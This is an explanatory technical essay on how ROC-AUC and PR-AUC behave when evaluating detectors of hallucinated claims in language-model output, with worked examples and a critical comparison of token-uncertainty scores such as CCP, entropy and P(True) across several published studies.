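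"Floor" means the value for a useless score and not the lowest possible value. ROC-AUC can fall to 0, but PR-AUC can't. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out the area for the worst ranking, with every negative above every positive:

$$\text{PR-AUC}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

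The minimum PR-AUC is about 0.05 at a base rate of 10% and 0.31 at 50%. Any method scores at least this much, as Boyd and colleagues note.

A PR-AUC can be misleading without its base rate. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 4,392 questions about images of the gut and compared nine ways to detect wrong answers. One method, RadFlag, checks an answer against other answers sampled from the same model. Its PR-AUC was 73% on MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. Because 76.5% of that model's answers were hallucinated, a random ranking would have scored higher than RadFlag, and even the worst possible ranking would have scored about 55%. RadFlag's ROC-AUC was 37%, below the 50% expected from a random ranking.

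An area well below the floor means that the score is informative but ranks claims in the wrong order. Reversing RadFlag's ranking would raise its ROC-AUC to 63%. The first thing to check is the sign, especially with PMI. If the sign is right, the reversed ranking may be real. Lawal and colleagues describe models that repeat the same wrong answer across samples, and a method that treats consistency as evidence of correctness will rank those answers as safe. Reversing the score and reporting the better number on the same labels would be a mistake, because the decision to reverse it was based on those labels.

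A method can score above chance on ROC-AUC but below chance on PR-AUC. On MedGemma-27B, where 61.1% of answers were hallucinated, the sampling method SelfCheckGPT had a ROC-AUC of 56.2%, above the chance level of 50%, and a PR-AUC of 60.3%, slightly below the chance level of 61.1%. Such a ranking sorts the answers somewhat better than chance overall but places too many correct answers near the top, where PR-AUC is most sensitive.

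Comparing models by PR-AUC is just as risky, because PR-AUC tends to be higher for a model that makes more mistakes. The highest token entropy in an answer had a PR-AUC of 86.0% on MedGemma-4B and 81.7% on MedGemma-27B, so it looks slightly better on the smaller model, which hallucinated more often. But its ROC-AUC was 59.5% on the smaller model and 80.9% on the larger one, which shows that it barely worked on the smaller model. Lawal and colleagues warn about this problem and report each model's hallucination rate.

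### Dividing by the base rate

Dividing PR-AUC by the base rate shows whether a method beats chance, because a useless score then gets 1 on any large dataset. RadFlag's 73% becomes 0.95, slightly below chance.

Dividing PR-AUC by the base rate $\pi$ does not make different test sets comparable, because the highest possible ratio is $1/\pi$. A perfect ranking gets 2 at a base rate of 50% and 20 at 5%. The two cohorts from *Model validation in machine learning* show how much the same classifier's scores can differ. The table also includes subtraction, rescaling between chance and perfect performance, and a normalised area proposed by Boyd and colleagues that runs from 0 for the worst ranking to 1 for the best.

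| Measure | 50% positive | 5% positive | Random ranking | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC | 0.918 | 0.463 | 0.50 and 0.05 | 1 |
| Divided by base rate | 1.84 | 9.26 | 1 | 2 and 20 |
| Minus base rate | 0.418 | 0.413 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.95 |
| Rescaled from chance to perfect | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
| Normalised as by Boyd and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.28 and 0.03 | 1 |

Subtraction appears to work here only by luck. After it, a perfect classifier would score 0.50 in one cohort and 0.95 in the other. Richardson and colleagues tried dividing, subtracting and rescaling in simulations, and none of these removed the dependence on the base rate, because the size of that dependence varies with the shape of each classifier's curve. Boyd and colleagues claim only that their version reduces the effect. It gives every test set the same range, but the score for a random ranking still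 varies between test sets.

Averaging PR-AUC over test sets with different shares of positives mixes scales, because the lowest possible area depends on that share. Boyd and colleagues give the example of a film database on which researchers average PR-AUC over many prediction tasks. In one task about half of the cases are positive, so the area can't fall below 0.31, while in another about 5% are positive and the minimum is close to zero. Averaging PR-AUC over languages or models with different error rates has the same problem.

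If two sets must be compared by PR-AUC, it is better to weight the supported claims so that both sets have the same base rate, and then compute precision from the weighted counts. This is equivalent to using the same $\pi$ for both sets in the precision formula. The comparison still assumes that the supported claims in the two sets are about equally hard to classify.

### Which class is positive

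Suppose someone takes supported claims as the positive class and ranks the same ten claims by confidence. The list turns upside down, with supported claims at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Each pair that was in the right order still is, so ROC-AUC remains 0.762. Average precision becomes

$$\frac{1}{7}\left(1 + 1 + 1 + \frac{4}{5} + \frac{5}{6} + \frac{6}{7} + \frac{7}{9}\right) = 0.895$$

The score is higher than the earlier 0.698 only because the more common class is now the positive one, which raises the base rate from 30% to 70%. With supported claims as the positive class, random scores would reach a PR-AUC of 0.89 on the GPT-3.5-turbo biographies, where FActScore rated 89.4% of the claims as supported.

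Papers differ on whether hallucinated or correct claims are the positive class. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) labels hallucinated claims 1 and truthful ones 0. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes PR-AUC as measuring how well a method ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones. Only the version with hallucinated claims as positive is much use for flagging errors, because the other mostly reflects precision on claims that nobody needs to check.

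Some papers don't state which class is positive, so readers have to work it out from the numbers. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, write that a value near 1 makes a metric a better "predictor of factuality", which suggests that factual answers are the positive class. On HotpotQA, a set of trivia-like questions, they report a ROC-AUC of 0.739 and a PR-AUC of 0.838 for plain log probability. Of the 1,000 answers they labelled for their analysis, 34.5% were factual.

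These figures don't fit together if factual answers are positive. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.739 goes with a PR-AUC of about 0.60 for the factual class and about 0.83 for the non-factual class. The argument doesn't need the bell curves, though. For a given ROC-AUC $A$, the highest PR-AUC comes from putting a share $A$ of the positives first, then all the negatives, then the remaining positives. This gives an upper limit of

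$$1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\ln(1 - \pi + \pi A)$$

With $\pi = 0.345$ and $A = 0.739$, the limit is 0.821, below the reported 0.838. So Joo and colleagues almost certainly counted non-factual answers as positive, even if their wording suggests otherwise. They computed the areas on 5,949 questions but the share of factual answers on only 1,000, so the share in the full set could differ. It would have to be at least 41% for 0.838 to be possible, and even then only with that bizarre ranking. Their results on a second question set, NQ-open, don't show which class was positive, because the two classes are nearly equal in size and the reported 0.680 lies between the values expected for each.

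### Ties, steps and straight lines

Tied scores are common in this field, for example with P(True) from repeated queries or with claim probability scores that round to 1. Some detectors output only yes or no. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* compares a trained scorer that gives graded output with language models that mark each token as wrong or not, and computes the language models' ROC-AUC and PR-AUC from those marks.

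ROC-AUC counts a tied pair as half, while PR-AUC depends on how the software interpolates between thresholds. The yes-or-no detector from the first section (1,000 claims, a base rate of 10%, recall of 60%, a false positive rate of 10% and precision of 40%) has a ROC-AUC of 0.75. Its precision-recall curve has only two real points, one for the claims it flags and one for flagging every claim.

| How the points are joined | PR-AUC |
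|---|---|
| Steps (average precision): 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Breaking the ties at random, on average | 0.31 |
| Straight lines, starting from precision 1 at recall 0 | 0.52 |

The straight lines nearly double the result because they assume that precision starts at 100% and declines evenly. This detector has no threshold at which it flags only a few claims with high precision. The starting value is also an assumption. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) notes that precision is undefined when recall is zero, because nothing has been flagged.

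Without ties, straight-line interpolation differs less from average precision and can give the lower value. For the ten claims, it gives 0.655, against an average precision of 0.698. Interpolation is therefore least suitable for comparing a graded score with a yes-or-no detector, because it favours the detector, whose scores are tied.

*Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (2024) examined ten tools that, by its estimate, more than 3,000 published studies had used. The tools can return different PR-AUC values for the same data, while most agree on ROC-AUC. One of them, PerfMeas, breaks ties by the order of the input file. If every claim had the same score and the file listed the unsupported ones first, PerfMeas would treat the ranking as perfect, even though the scores don't distinguish the claims. According to the study's preprint, drawing straight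 lines between tied scores is a source of over-optimistic values.

The name of a measure also doesn't reliably show how it was computed. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports "average precision" but computes it with the trapezoidal rule, which joins points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines.

You can quickly test any PR-AUC function by giving it the real labels and the same score for every claim. By the usual convention, which *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) also follows, the result should equal the base rate. For the ten claims, a function that joins the curve's points with steps returns the base rate, 0.30, while one that joins them with straight lines returns 0.65.

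### Equal areas and the top of the list

Two rankings with the same ROC-AUC can differ greatly in usefulness to someone who checks only the first few claims. Suppose a second score puts the three unsupported claims at ranks 2, 4 and 5. It also orders 16 of the 21 pairs correctly, but its average precision is only 0.533 because the top-ranked claim is a false alarm and two of the three unsupported claims don't appear until ranks 4 and 5.

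In the endoscopy test, mean and maximum token entropy had almost the same ROC-AUC on the model Lingshu-32B (74.6% and 74.7%), but their PR-AUCs were 74.8% and 62.0%, with a base rate of 44.1%. Comparing them by ROC-AUC alone would miss this difference. The reverse can also happen, because a ranking that is weak at the top may be better at finding the last few errors.

A partial ROC-AUC is another way to look at the top. It covers only false positive rates up to some limit $f$, often 0.1. The raw area $A_f$ is hard to read, so software usually applies the McClish correction, which puts a random ranking at 0.5 and a perfect one at 1:

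$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{A_f - f^2/2}{f - f^2/2}\right)$$

With the false positive rate limited to 0.2, the first ranking of the ten claims has a raw partial area of 0.086 and a corrected area of 0.68. The second ranking has a raw partial area of 0.019 and a corrected area of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Like the full ROC-AUC, the partial area doesn't change when every supported claim appears twice.

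Richardson and colleagues recommend the partial area under the ROC curve where only the highest scores matter. They compared a leading model for predicting antibody binding sites with a simple baseline. The leading model was ahead by 0.02 in ROC-AUC, 0.09 in PR-AUC and 0.07 in the partial area up to a false positive rate of 0.1. These measures have different scales, so the larger gap in PR-AUC isn't evidence of a bigger improvement than the gap in partial area. But the partial area did show an advantage that was barely visible in the full ROC-AUC.

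The limit on the false positive rate needs careful choice when errors are rare. If 1% of claims are unsupported, a false positive rate of 0.1 means 99 false alarms per 1,000 claims against at most ten hits, so a limit of 0.01 would be more sensible. The limit should be set before anyone sees the results. A very low limit, however, leaves few supported claims in the calculation, which makes the area noisy.

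Researchers also compute PR-AUC over only part of the recall range. Dentan and colleagues, for example, averaged precision up to a recall of 20%. Others keep only the high-recall end, because precision at low recall depends on a handful of claims. Boyd and colleagues show that keeping only this end increases the share of the area that even the worst possible ranking gets. At a base rate of 30%, that ranking gets 17% of the full area, but 24% of the area available between recalls of 0.5 and 1.

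### Is PR-AUC the better measure when errors are rare?

Many researchers think ROC-AUC can mislead when unsupported claims are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that people draw wrong conclusions from ROC plots of imbalanced data because they misread a low false positive rate. For example, a system might find 60 of the 100 unsupported claims in a set of 10,000. If its false positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, the point on the ROC curve hardly moves, but false alarms increase from 99 to 198 and precision falls from 38% to 23%. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the same reason for calling ROC-AUC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance.

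Papers on hallucination often repeat the advice, though not consistently. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* calls PR-AUC more informative because wrong tokens are sparse, while *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) chose ROC-AUC because it is robust to class imbalance. Both choices respond to imbalance, and both are reasonable, since the first team wanted to see the false alarms and the second wanted to compare languages with different error rates.

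Errors are sometimes common. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' results over nine data sets, a method with an average ROC-AUC of 50% also has an average PR-AUC of about 50%, which suggests that roughly half of the claims they tested were false. Yet they justify PR-AUC by saying that modern models hallucinate relatively rarely.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that PR-AUC is better than ROC-AUC for comparing models when classes are imbalanced. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The usual reference was Davis and Goadrich (2006), who argue that the precision-recall curve can be more informative but do not say that the area under it is better for choosing between models.

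Their mathematical argument rewrites the two areas in the same form. Pick an unsupported claim at random and set the threshold at its score $t$. Let $F(t)$ be the false positive rate there and $Q(t)$ the share of all claims that the system flags. Then

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F(t)]$$

$$\text{PR-AUC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(t)}{Q(t)}\right]$$

For the ten claims, $F$ takes the values 0, 1/7 and 4/7, and $Q$ takes the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, which again gives a ROC-AUC of 0.762 and a PR-AUC of 0.698. The only difference between the two metrics that depends on the method is that PR-AUC divides by $Q(t)$. Because $Q(t)$ is small near the top of the list, a false alarm there lowers PR-AUC a lot.

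Correcting the ranking one swap at a time shows the effect. The ten claims contain two places where a supported claim sits directly above an unsupported one, at ranks 2 and 3 and at ranks 6 and 7. Swapping either pair raises ROC-AUC from 0.762 to 0.810. Average precision rises from 0.698 to 0.810 for the upper swap, but only to 0.722 for the lower one. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any ranking. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on imbalance alone.

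"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" recommends ROC-AUC for comparing methods without a particular use in mind. It also recommends ROC-AUC where missing a case would do serious harm, because missed cases tend to have low scores. It accepts PR-AUC where false alarms are a serious problem and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as in information retrieval. Highlighting a few doubtful claims for a busy reader is close to information retrieval, but ROC-AUC is the better fit for screening a medical text, where every wrong dose must be found.

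Their more worrying result is that PR-AUC can favor a group with far more positives than another. That group's members tend to fill the top of the list, where improvements raise PR-AUC the most. Their proof shows that, as positives become very rare in one group, the single repair that raises PR-AUC the most will almost certainly involve only members of the other. The proof assumes that scores are perfectly calibrated for the group with rare positives, so that a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of being positive.

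The experiments are weaker evidence for the result than the proof is. In simulations of two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by PR-AUC mainly helped the group with more positives. In one version it made the ranking within the other group worse, but that version had 100 cases per group, so the group with the 1% rate had about one positive. On four real data sets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar positive rates, and it grew as the difference between the rates increased.

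Biographies contain such groups. Min and colleagues found a far larger share of unsupported facts for obscure people than for famous ones. Choosing a score by PR-AUC on a mixture of the two could favour one that sorts claims about obscure people well but does little to sort claims about famous people. Token scores aren't calibrated, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but PR-AUC still gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. The remedy is to compute the areas for each group as well as for the whole set, which takes little extra work.

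Later replies have not restored the general claim. Richardson and colleagues, who saw the preprint while their own paper was in review, agree that the preference for PR-AUC rests on a misunderstanding. According to Blopig, a research group's blog, PR-AUC is biased as a target for optimisation but is still a good measure for evaluation. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) argues the opposite, using three data sets with between 0.17% and 2.9% positives. Its abstract argues that ROC-AUC can hide differences that matter when false positives and false negatives have unequal costs. That is true, but McDermott and colleagues had already granted this argument about costs.

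Sampling noise is a separate consideration, and it may be the more important one for token scores. *Resolving power* (2023) used simulations to compare how well the two areas distinguish models of slightly different quality. PR-AUC did worse for models with a ROC-AUC of 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, whatever the share of positives, and by around 30% when both quality and that share were low. It did better only for models at 0.95 with at most 20% positives. Most token scores on claims have a ROC-AUC well below 0.85. So when unsupported claims are rare, PR-AUC better reflects the false alarms a reader will see, but it needs more labelled claims to show that one score is better than another.

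## Which scores detect unsupported claims best

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) had the highest ROC-AUC, or tied for it, in all 16 tests below in which models scored their own text, but it is not a strong detector. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.78, with a median of about 0.67, so in a typical test it ranked an unsupported claim above a supported one about two times in three. The simpler token scores usually did worse, by 0.01 to 0.19.

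### Six scores on the same biographies

Vashurin and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the basic scores. Four models wrote biographies of 100 people in each of five settings, and GPT-4 labelled the claims. Each cell lists ROC-AUC, then PR-AUC.

| Score | English, Mistral 7b | English, Jais 13b | Arabic, Jais 13b | Russian, Vikhr 7b | Chinese, Yi 6b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim probability (MSP) | 0.65 / 0.33 | 0.65 / 0.41 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.51 / 0.17 |
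| Perplexity | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.23 | 0.48 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.58 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.19 |
| PMI | 0.44 / 0.19 | 0.45 / 0.23 | 0.47 / 0.14 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.50 / 0.17 |
| P(True) | 0.62 / 0.30 | 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.16 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.61 / 0.25 |
| CCP | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0.61 / 0.25 |
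| Base rate | 20.5% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 58.6% | 20.0% |

On the Mistral biographies, CCP is well ahead on both measures, and its PR-AUC is more than twice the base rate. Claim probability, perplexity, entropy and P(True) are within 0.03 of each other on ROC-AUC.

For Jais, CCP beats claim probability by only 0.03 in English but by 0.13 in Arabic. Arabic is also the only setting where perplexity has a higher ROC-AUC than claim probability. In Arabic, entropy has a lower ROC-AUC than both perplexity and claim probability but a slightly higher PR-AUC, which means that it did better near the top of the ranking.

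In Russian, perplexity is no better than chance at 0.48, while claim probability reaches 0.59. The two scores differ only in how they treat length, so most of claim probability's signal here probably came from the number of tokens, with longer claims more often labelled unsupported. Ranking the claims by token count alone would test this.

In Chinese, every score based only on token probabilities performs at chance, but CCP and P(True) both reach 0.61. CCP starts from the same distributions as entropy, so those distributions contain some information about errors, but it was usable only after an NLI model had sorted the alternatives by meaning.

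PMI is below chance in four settings and at chance in the fifth. With its sign reversed, it would beat claim probability only in Russian, by 0.61 to 0.59. The performance of P(True) depends heavily on the model. It ranks second in Russian and joint first in Chinese, but is close to chance for Jais in both languages.

### Reading the PR-AUCs against their base rates

CCP seems to have separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well for Russian and for Jais in English, with ROC-AUCs of 0.67 and 0.68. Its PR-AUC was 0.80 for Russian, its highest in the table, and 0.47 for Jais, but PR-AUC depends on the base rate, which was 58.6% for Russian and 16.7% for Jais. The PR-AUC was 1.4 times the base rate for Russian and 2.8 times for Jais. These ratios aren't directly comparable either, because the highest possible values are 1.7 and 6.0.

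The 2.8 ratio of PR-AUC to base rate is also probably too high. PMI ranks the English Jais claims slightly worse than chance, yet its PR-AUC of 0.23 is above the stated base rate of 16.7%. In Arabic, where the base rate is almost the same, CCP has a higher ROC-AUC (0.73) but a much lower PR-AUC (0.30). If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.68 at the English base rate should give a PR-AUC of about 0.30, not 0.47.

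Under the same assumption, all six pairs of figures in that column imply a base rate between 25% and 30%. At 27%, CCP's ratio would be 1.7. Perhaps the researchers computed the areas on a somewhat different set of claims from the one they counted.

The Russian figures suggest a base rate nearer two thirds, which would reduce CCP's ratio to 1.2. They also show that the hand-checked Russian sample discussed earlier, in which only 15.6% of claims were unsupported, isn't representative of the scored claims. Given the upper limit on PR-AUC in the previous section, PMI could have a ROC-AUC of 0.39 and a PR-AUC of 0.61 only if GPT-4 labeled at least about 44% of the scored claims unsupported. These figures don't show whether GPT-4's labels were correct.

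### PR-AUCs that are too low to be possible

An earlier experiment by Fadeeva and colleagues, who proposed CCP, used FActScore labels on English biographies. They did not test PMI.

| Score | Mistral 7b | Vicuna 13b | Jais 13b | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim probability | 0.59 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.13 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.17 | 0.61 / 0.21 | 0.53 / 0.11 |
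| Maximum token entropy | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.12 |
| P(True) | 0.53 / 0.24 | 0.61 / 0.21 | 0.55 / 0.19 | 0.53 / 0.17 |
| CCP | 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.66 / 0.24 | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.58 / 0.14 |
| Base rate | 28.9% | 21.8% | 15.7% | 10.6% |

CCP has the highest ROC-AUC for every model, 0.04 to 0.07 above the next-best score. P(True) has the highest PR-AUC for GPT-3.5-turbo even though its ROC-AUC is only 0.53, so it must have placed some unsupported claims very near the top of its ranking.

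Something is wrong with the first two columns, however. Claim probability's PR-AUC is 0.26 for Mistral and 0.18 for Vicuna, below the base rates of 0.289 and 0.218, although its ROC-AUC is about 0.6 for both. For Vicuna, CCP is the only score with a PR-AUC above the base rate. Fadeeva and colleagues do not explain this.

A ranking can be above chance on ROC-AUC and below it on PR-AUC, but only by a little. To see how little, pick an unsupported claim at random and set the threshold at its score. Let $R$ be the recall at that threshold and $Q$ the share of all claims that the system flags. PR-AUC is then the average of $\pi R/Q$, where $\pi$ is the base rate. With a ROC-AUC of $A$, recall averages one half and the false positive rate averages $1-A$, so

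$$\mathbb{E}[Q] = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)(1-A)$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{Q}\right]\cdot\mathbb{E}[Q] \;\geq\; \left(\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{R}\,\big]\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2$$

and combining the two leads to a minimum for any large set of claims without many ties:

$$\text{PR-AUC} \;\geq\; \frac{8\pi}{9\left[\pi + 2(1-\pi)(1-A)\right]}$$

| Score | Mistral 7b, minimum | Mistral 7b, reported | Vicuna 13b, minimum | Vicuna 13b, reported |
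|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim probability | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| P(True) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| CCP | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

All five Vicuna figures, including CCP's, are below the minimum. Claim probability can have a ROC-AUC of 0.60 and a PR-AUC of 0.18 only if at most about 17% of the Vicuna claims are unsupported, so the areas and the base rates can't describe the same claims. The researchers may have computed the areas on a subset, or averaged them over parts of the data with different base rates. The Jais and GPT-3.5-turbo columns don't have this conflict. Three of Vashurin and colleagues' Chinese figures (0.16 for perplexity and 0.17 for both claim probability and PMI) are also slightly below their minimum of 0.18, and their Arabic figure for PMI, 0.14, is just below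 its minimum of 0.15.

None of this changes the ranking of the scores within a column, as long as the researchers computed them all on the same claims. But it means readers shouldn't treat the Vicuna or Mistral PR-AUCs as multiples of the printed base rate.

The two studies agree closely on Jais in English, where the ROC-AUC of each score differs by at most 0.03. For Mistral, CCP has a ROC-AUC of 0.66 with FActScore labels and 0.74 in the other study, and the other scores also perform worse with FActScore labels. Noisier labels would lower ROC-AUC, but they should have lowered it for Jais too.

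Fadeeva and colleagues also recomputed ROC-AUC using only the first two or five sentences of each biography. Every score's ROC-AUC fell as they included more of the text, perhaps because biographies tend to open with well-known facts. With GPT-3.5-turbo, CCP had the highest ROC-AUC only on the full text.

### The same scores with human labels

FActScore's mistakes seem to favour CCP, as described earlier, and human labels avoid this problem. Fadeeva and colleagues report only ROC-AUC for these sets.

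| Claims | Base rate | Claim probability | Perplexity | Entropy | P(True) | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Vicuna 13b | 29.9% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Chinese, Yi 6b | 6.0% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Arabic, Jais 13b | 27.0% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | 7.5% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7b | 27.4% | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

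CCP is still first in every row, so automatic labelling doesn't fully explain its lead. But the sets are small. Only the Chinese set has more than about 50 unsupported claims, and CCP's lead over P(True) there is negligible. CCP was clearly ahead on the first few claims of each Chinese biography, but P(True) mostly caught up as the text went on.

The Russian results help test the length explanation. Claim probability again beats perplexity, by 0.05 with human labels, but perplexity is well above chance. Length may therefore explain only part of claim probability's advantage in Russian.

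### Short answers to factual questions

The other large comparisons come from a group in France that works with short answers and splits them into pieces by rule. The table combines the automatically labelled *MUCH* with Dentan and colleagues' hand-labelled set of 9,359 claims from 698 answers by 16 models. The PR-AUC in the last column covers only recall up to 20%, so it can't be compared with any other PR-AUC here. For the hand-labelled set, each figure is the score's best result on that measure across all tested settings.

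| Score | *MUCH*, ROC-AUC | *MUCH*, PR-AUC | Hand-labelled, ROC-AUC | Hand-labelled, PR-AUC up to 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim probability | 0.732 | 0.574 | 0.661 | 0.450 |
| Top token's probability | 0.732 | 0.582 | 0.669 | 0.685 |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.591 | 0.673 | 0.704 |
| SAR | 0.746 | 0.603 | 0.677 | 0.672 |
| Kernel Token Contradiction | – | – | 0.680 | 0.781 |
| CCP | 0.772 | 0.639 | 0.691 | 0.686 |

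*MUCH* doesn't state its base rate of wrong claims. Multiplying the share of answers with an error (60.4%) by the average share of wrong claims in those answers (49.8%) gives about 30%, though this weights short and long answers equally. By this estimate, CCP's PR-AUC is a little over twice the base rate, and claim probability's is a little under twice.

The simple scores look much better on *MUCH* than on biographies, where their ROC-AUC rarely exceeds 0.65. Part of the reason is probably the filter that removed answers with disputed labels. Mixing models could also explain part of the difference. By the same rough multiplication, about 52% of Gemma's claims are wrong, compared with about 21% for each of the two Llama models. If the researchers computed ROC-AUC over all the models together, as they seem to have done, a score would gain from being higher for Gemma in general, even if it could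 not tell Gemma's right claims from its wrong ones. Computing ROC-AUC separately for each model would show whether mixing them raised the results.

CCP beats token entropy by 0.035 on *MUCH* with all four languages combined. CCP and SAR both did worse outside English, particularly in Spanish. The researchers attribute this to the NLI model, which was built for English. A multilingual NLI model might do better.

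On the hand-labelled set, CCP's lead fell to 0.011 over Kernel Token Contradiction and 0.018 over entropy, and all six scores were within about 0.03 of each other. CCP achieved this lead only with the largest NLI model, which has 350 million parameters. With the 100-million-parameter model, its best ROC-AUC was 0.673, the same as token entropy, which needs no second model. This conflicts with the biography results, where the smaller NLI models worked as well as the large one.

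Dentan and colleagues also ran the scores on a second set of 4,673 answers. CCP again led with 0.775, followed by Kernel Token Contradiction with 0.752 and entropy with 0.737. This set is *MUCH* without the 200 answers that people had labelled, so the result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

### The most uncertain claims

CCP's advantage disappears among the claims that a system would flag first. Up to a recall of 20% on the hand-labelled set, average precision was 78% for Kernel Token Contradiction, 70% for token entropy, 69% for CCP and 45% for claim probability. The paper doesn't report the base rate, the share of claims in this set that are unsupported. Token entropy's PR-AUC over the full recall range was 0.452, which fits a base rate of just under 30% if the scores follow bell curves.

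The 78% may be somewhat inflated, because Dentan and colleagues tried 30 settings of their own score on this set, against 18 for CCP, three for entropy and one for claim probability. The best of 30 noisy results tends to be higher than the best of three. All eight settings that they report in detail beat every other score, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole lead, although they picked those eight from the 30 because of their results.

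Dentan and colleagues then ran the eight settings unchanged on the 4,673 automatically labelled answers. The best setting had an average precision of 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for CCP and 88.8% for entropy. They point out that these labels are less reliable, and that a few wrong labels can have a large effect at the top of the ranking. They may be right, but so far the advantage over CCP appears only in the set of 698 answers, while the advantage over entropy appears in both sets.

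### Single entities instead of claims

*HalluEntity* (2025) reports quite different results. It used 17 models to score individual entities and neutral words in biographies written by ChatGPT. The first two columns are for Llama 3 8B, and the last covers all 17 models. The base rate is 15%.

| Score | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.541–0.619 |
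| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.543–0.656 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.555–0.571 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.653–0.705 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.744–0.785 |

Focus, the best score here, adds a token's negative log probability to a measure based on its entropy. It sets the result to zero for every token except keywords, such as names and nouns, and uses the model's attention weights to carry uncertainty forward from earlier tokens. The French group left Focus out of both comparisons because fast implementations of attention do not store those weights.

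CCP is no better than the plain scores on ROC-AUC, although it has a higher PR-AUC. For 16 of the 17 models, no CCP threshold gave a higher F1 score than flagging every entity. This may be because the study seems to have given the NLI model all the preceding text when computing CCP, and CCP did worse with too much context in tests by Fadeeva and colleagues. The models were also scoring another model's text, which is a poor test of any token score.

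Focus's lead comes partly from differences in error rates between parts of speech. Yeh and colleagues report that 31% of proper nouns, 34% of nouns and 36% of numbers were wrong, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words. Given these rates and the frequency of each class, a rule that flagged every noun, name and number would have a word-level ROC-AUC of roughly 0.63. That is better than CCP or entropy, and it requires no language model. Yeh and colleagues also note that Focus often flags correct names.

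Their analysis does give two good reasons why token probabilities work poorly on names. A list of an actor's films can begin with any of them, so each title has a low probability and high entropy even if all are correct. Errors also become more common as a sentence goes on, rising from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six, while the models become more confident. Average log probability therefore raises false alarms at the start of a sentence and misses errors at the end.

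Yeh and colleagues also found that every score performed poorly on biographies with few errors, with an F1 of around 0.2. This is only weak evidence that the scores rank entities badly, because fewer than 10% of the entities in those biographies are wrong, and at that base rate even a fairly good ranking has low precision.

### What holds across the test sets

Sixteen tests scored text with the same model that wrote it: five by Vashurin and colleagues, nine by Fadeeva and colleagues, *MUCH*, and the hand-labelled set of Dentan and colleagues. This excludes *HalluEntity*, because its models did not write the text. This table counts how often each score had the higher published ROC-AUC.

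| Comparison | Tests | First higher | Equal | Second higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP and claim probability | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| CCP and token entropy | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| CCP and P(True) | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Claim probability and perplexity | 14 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
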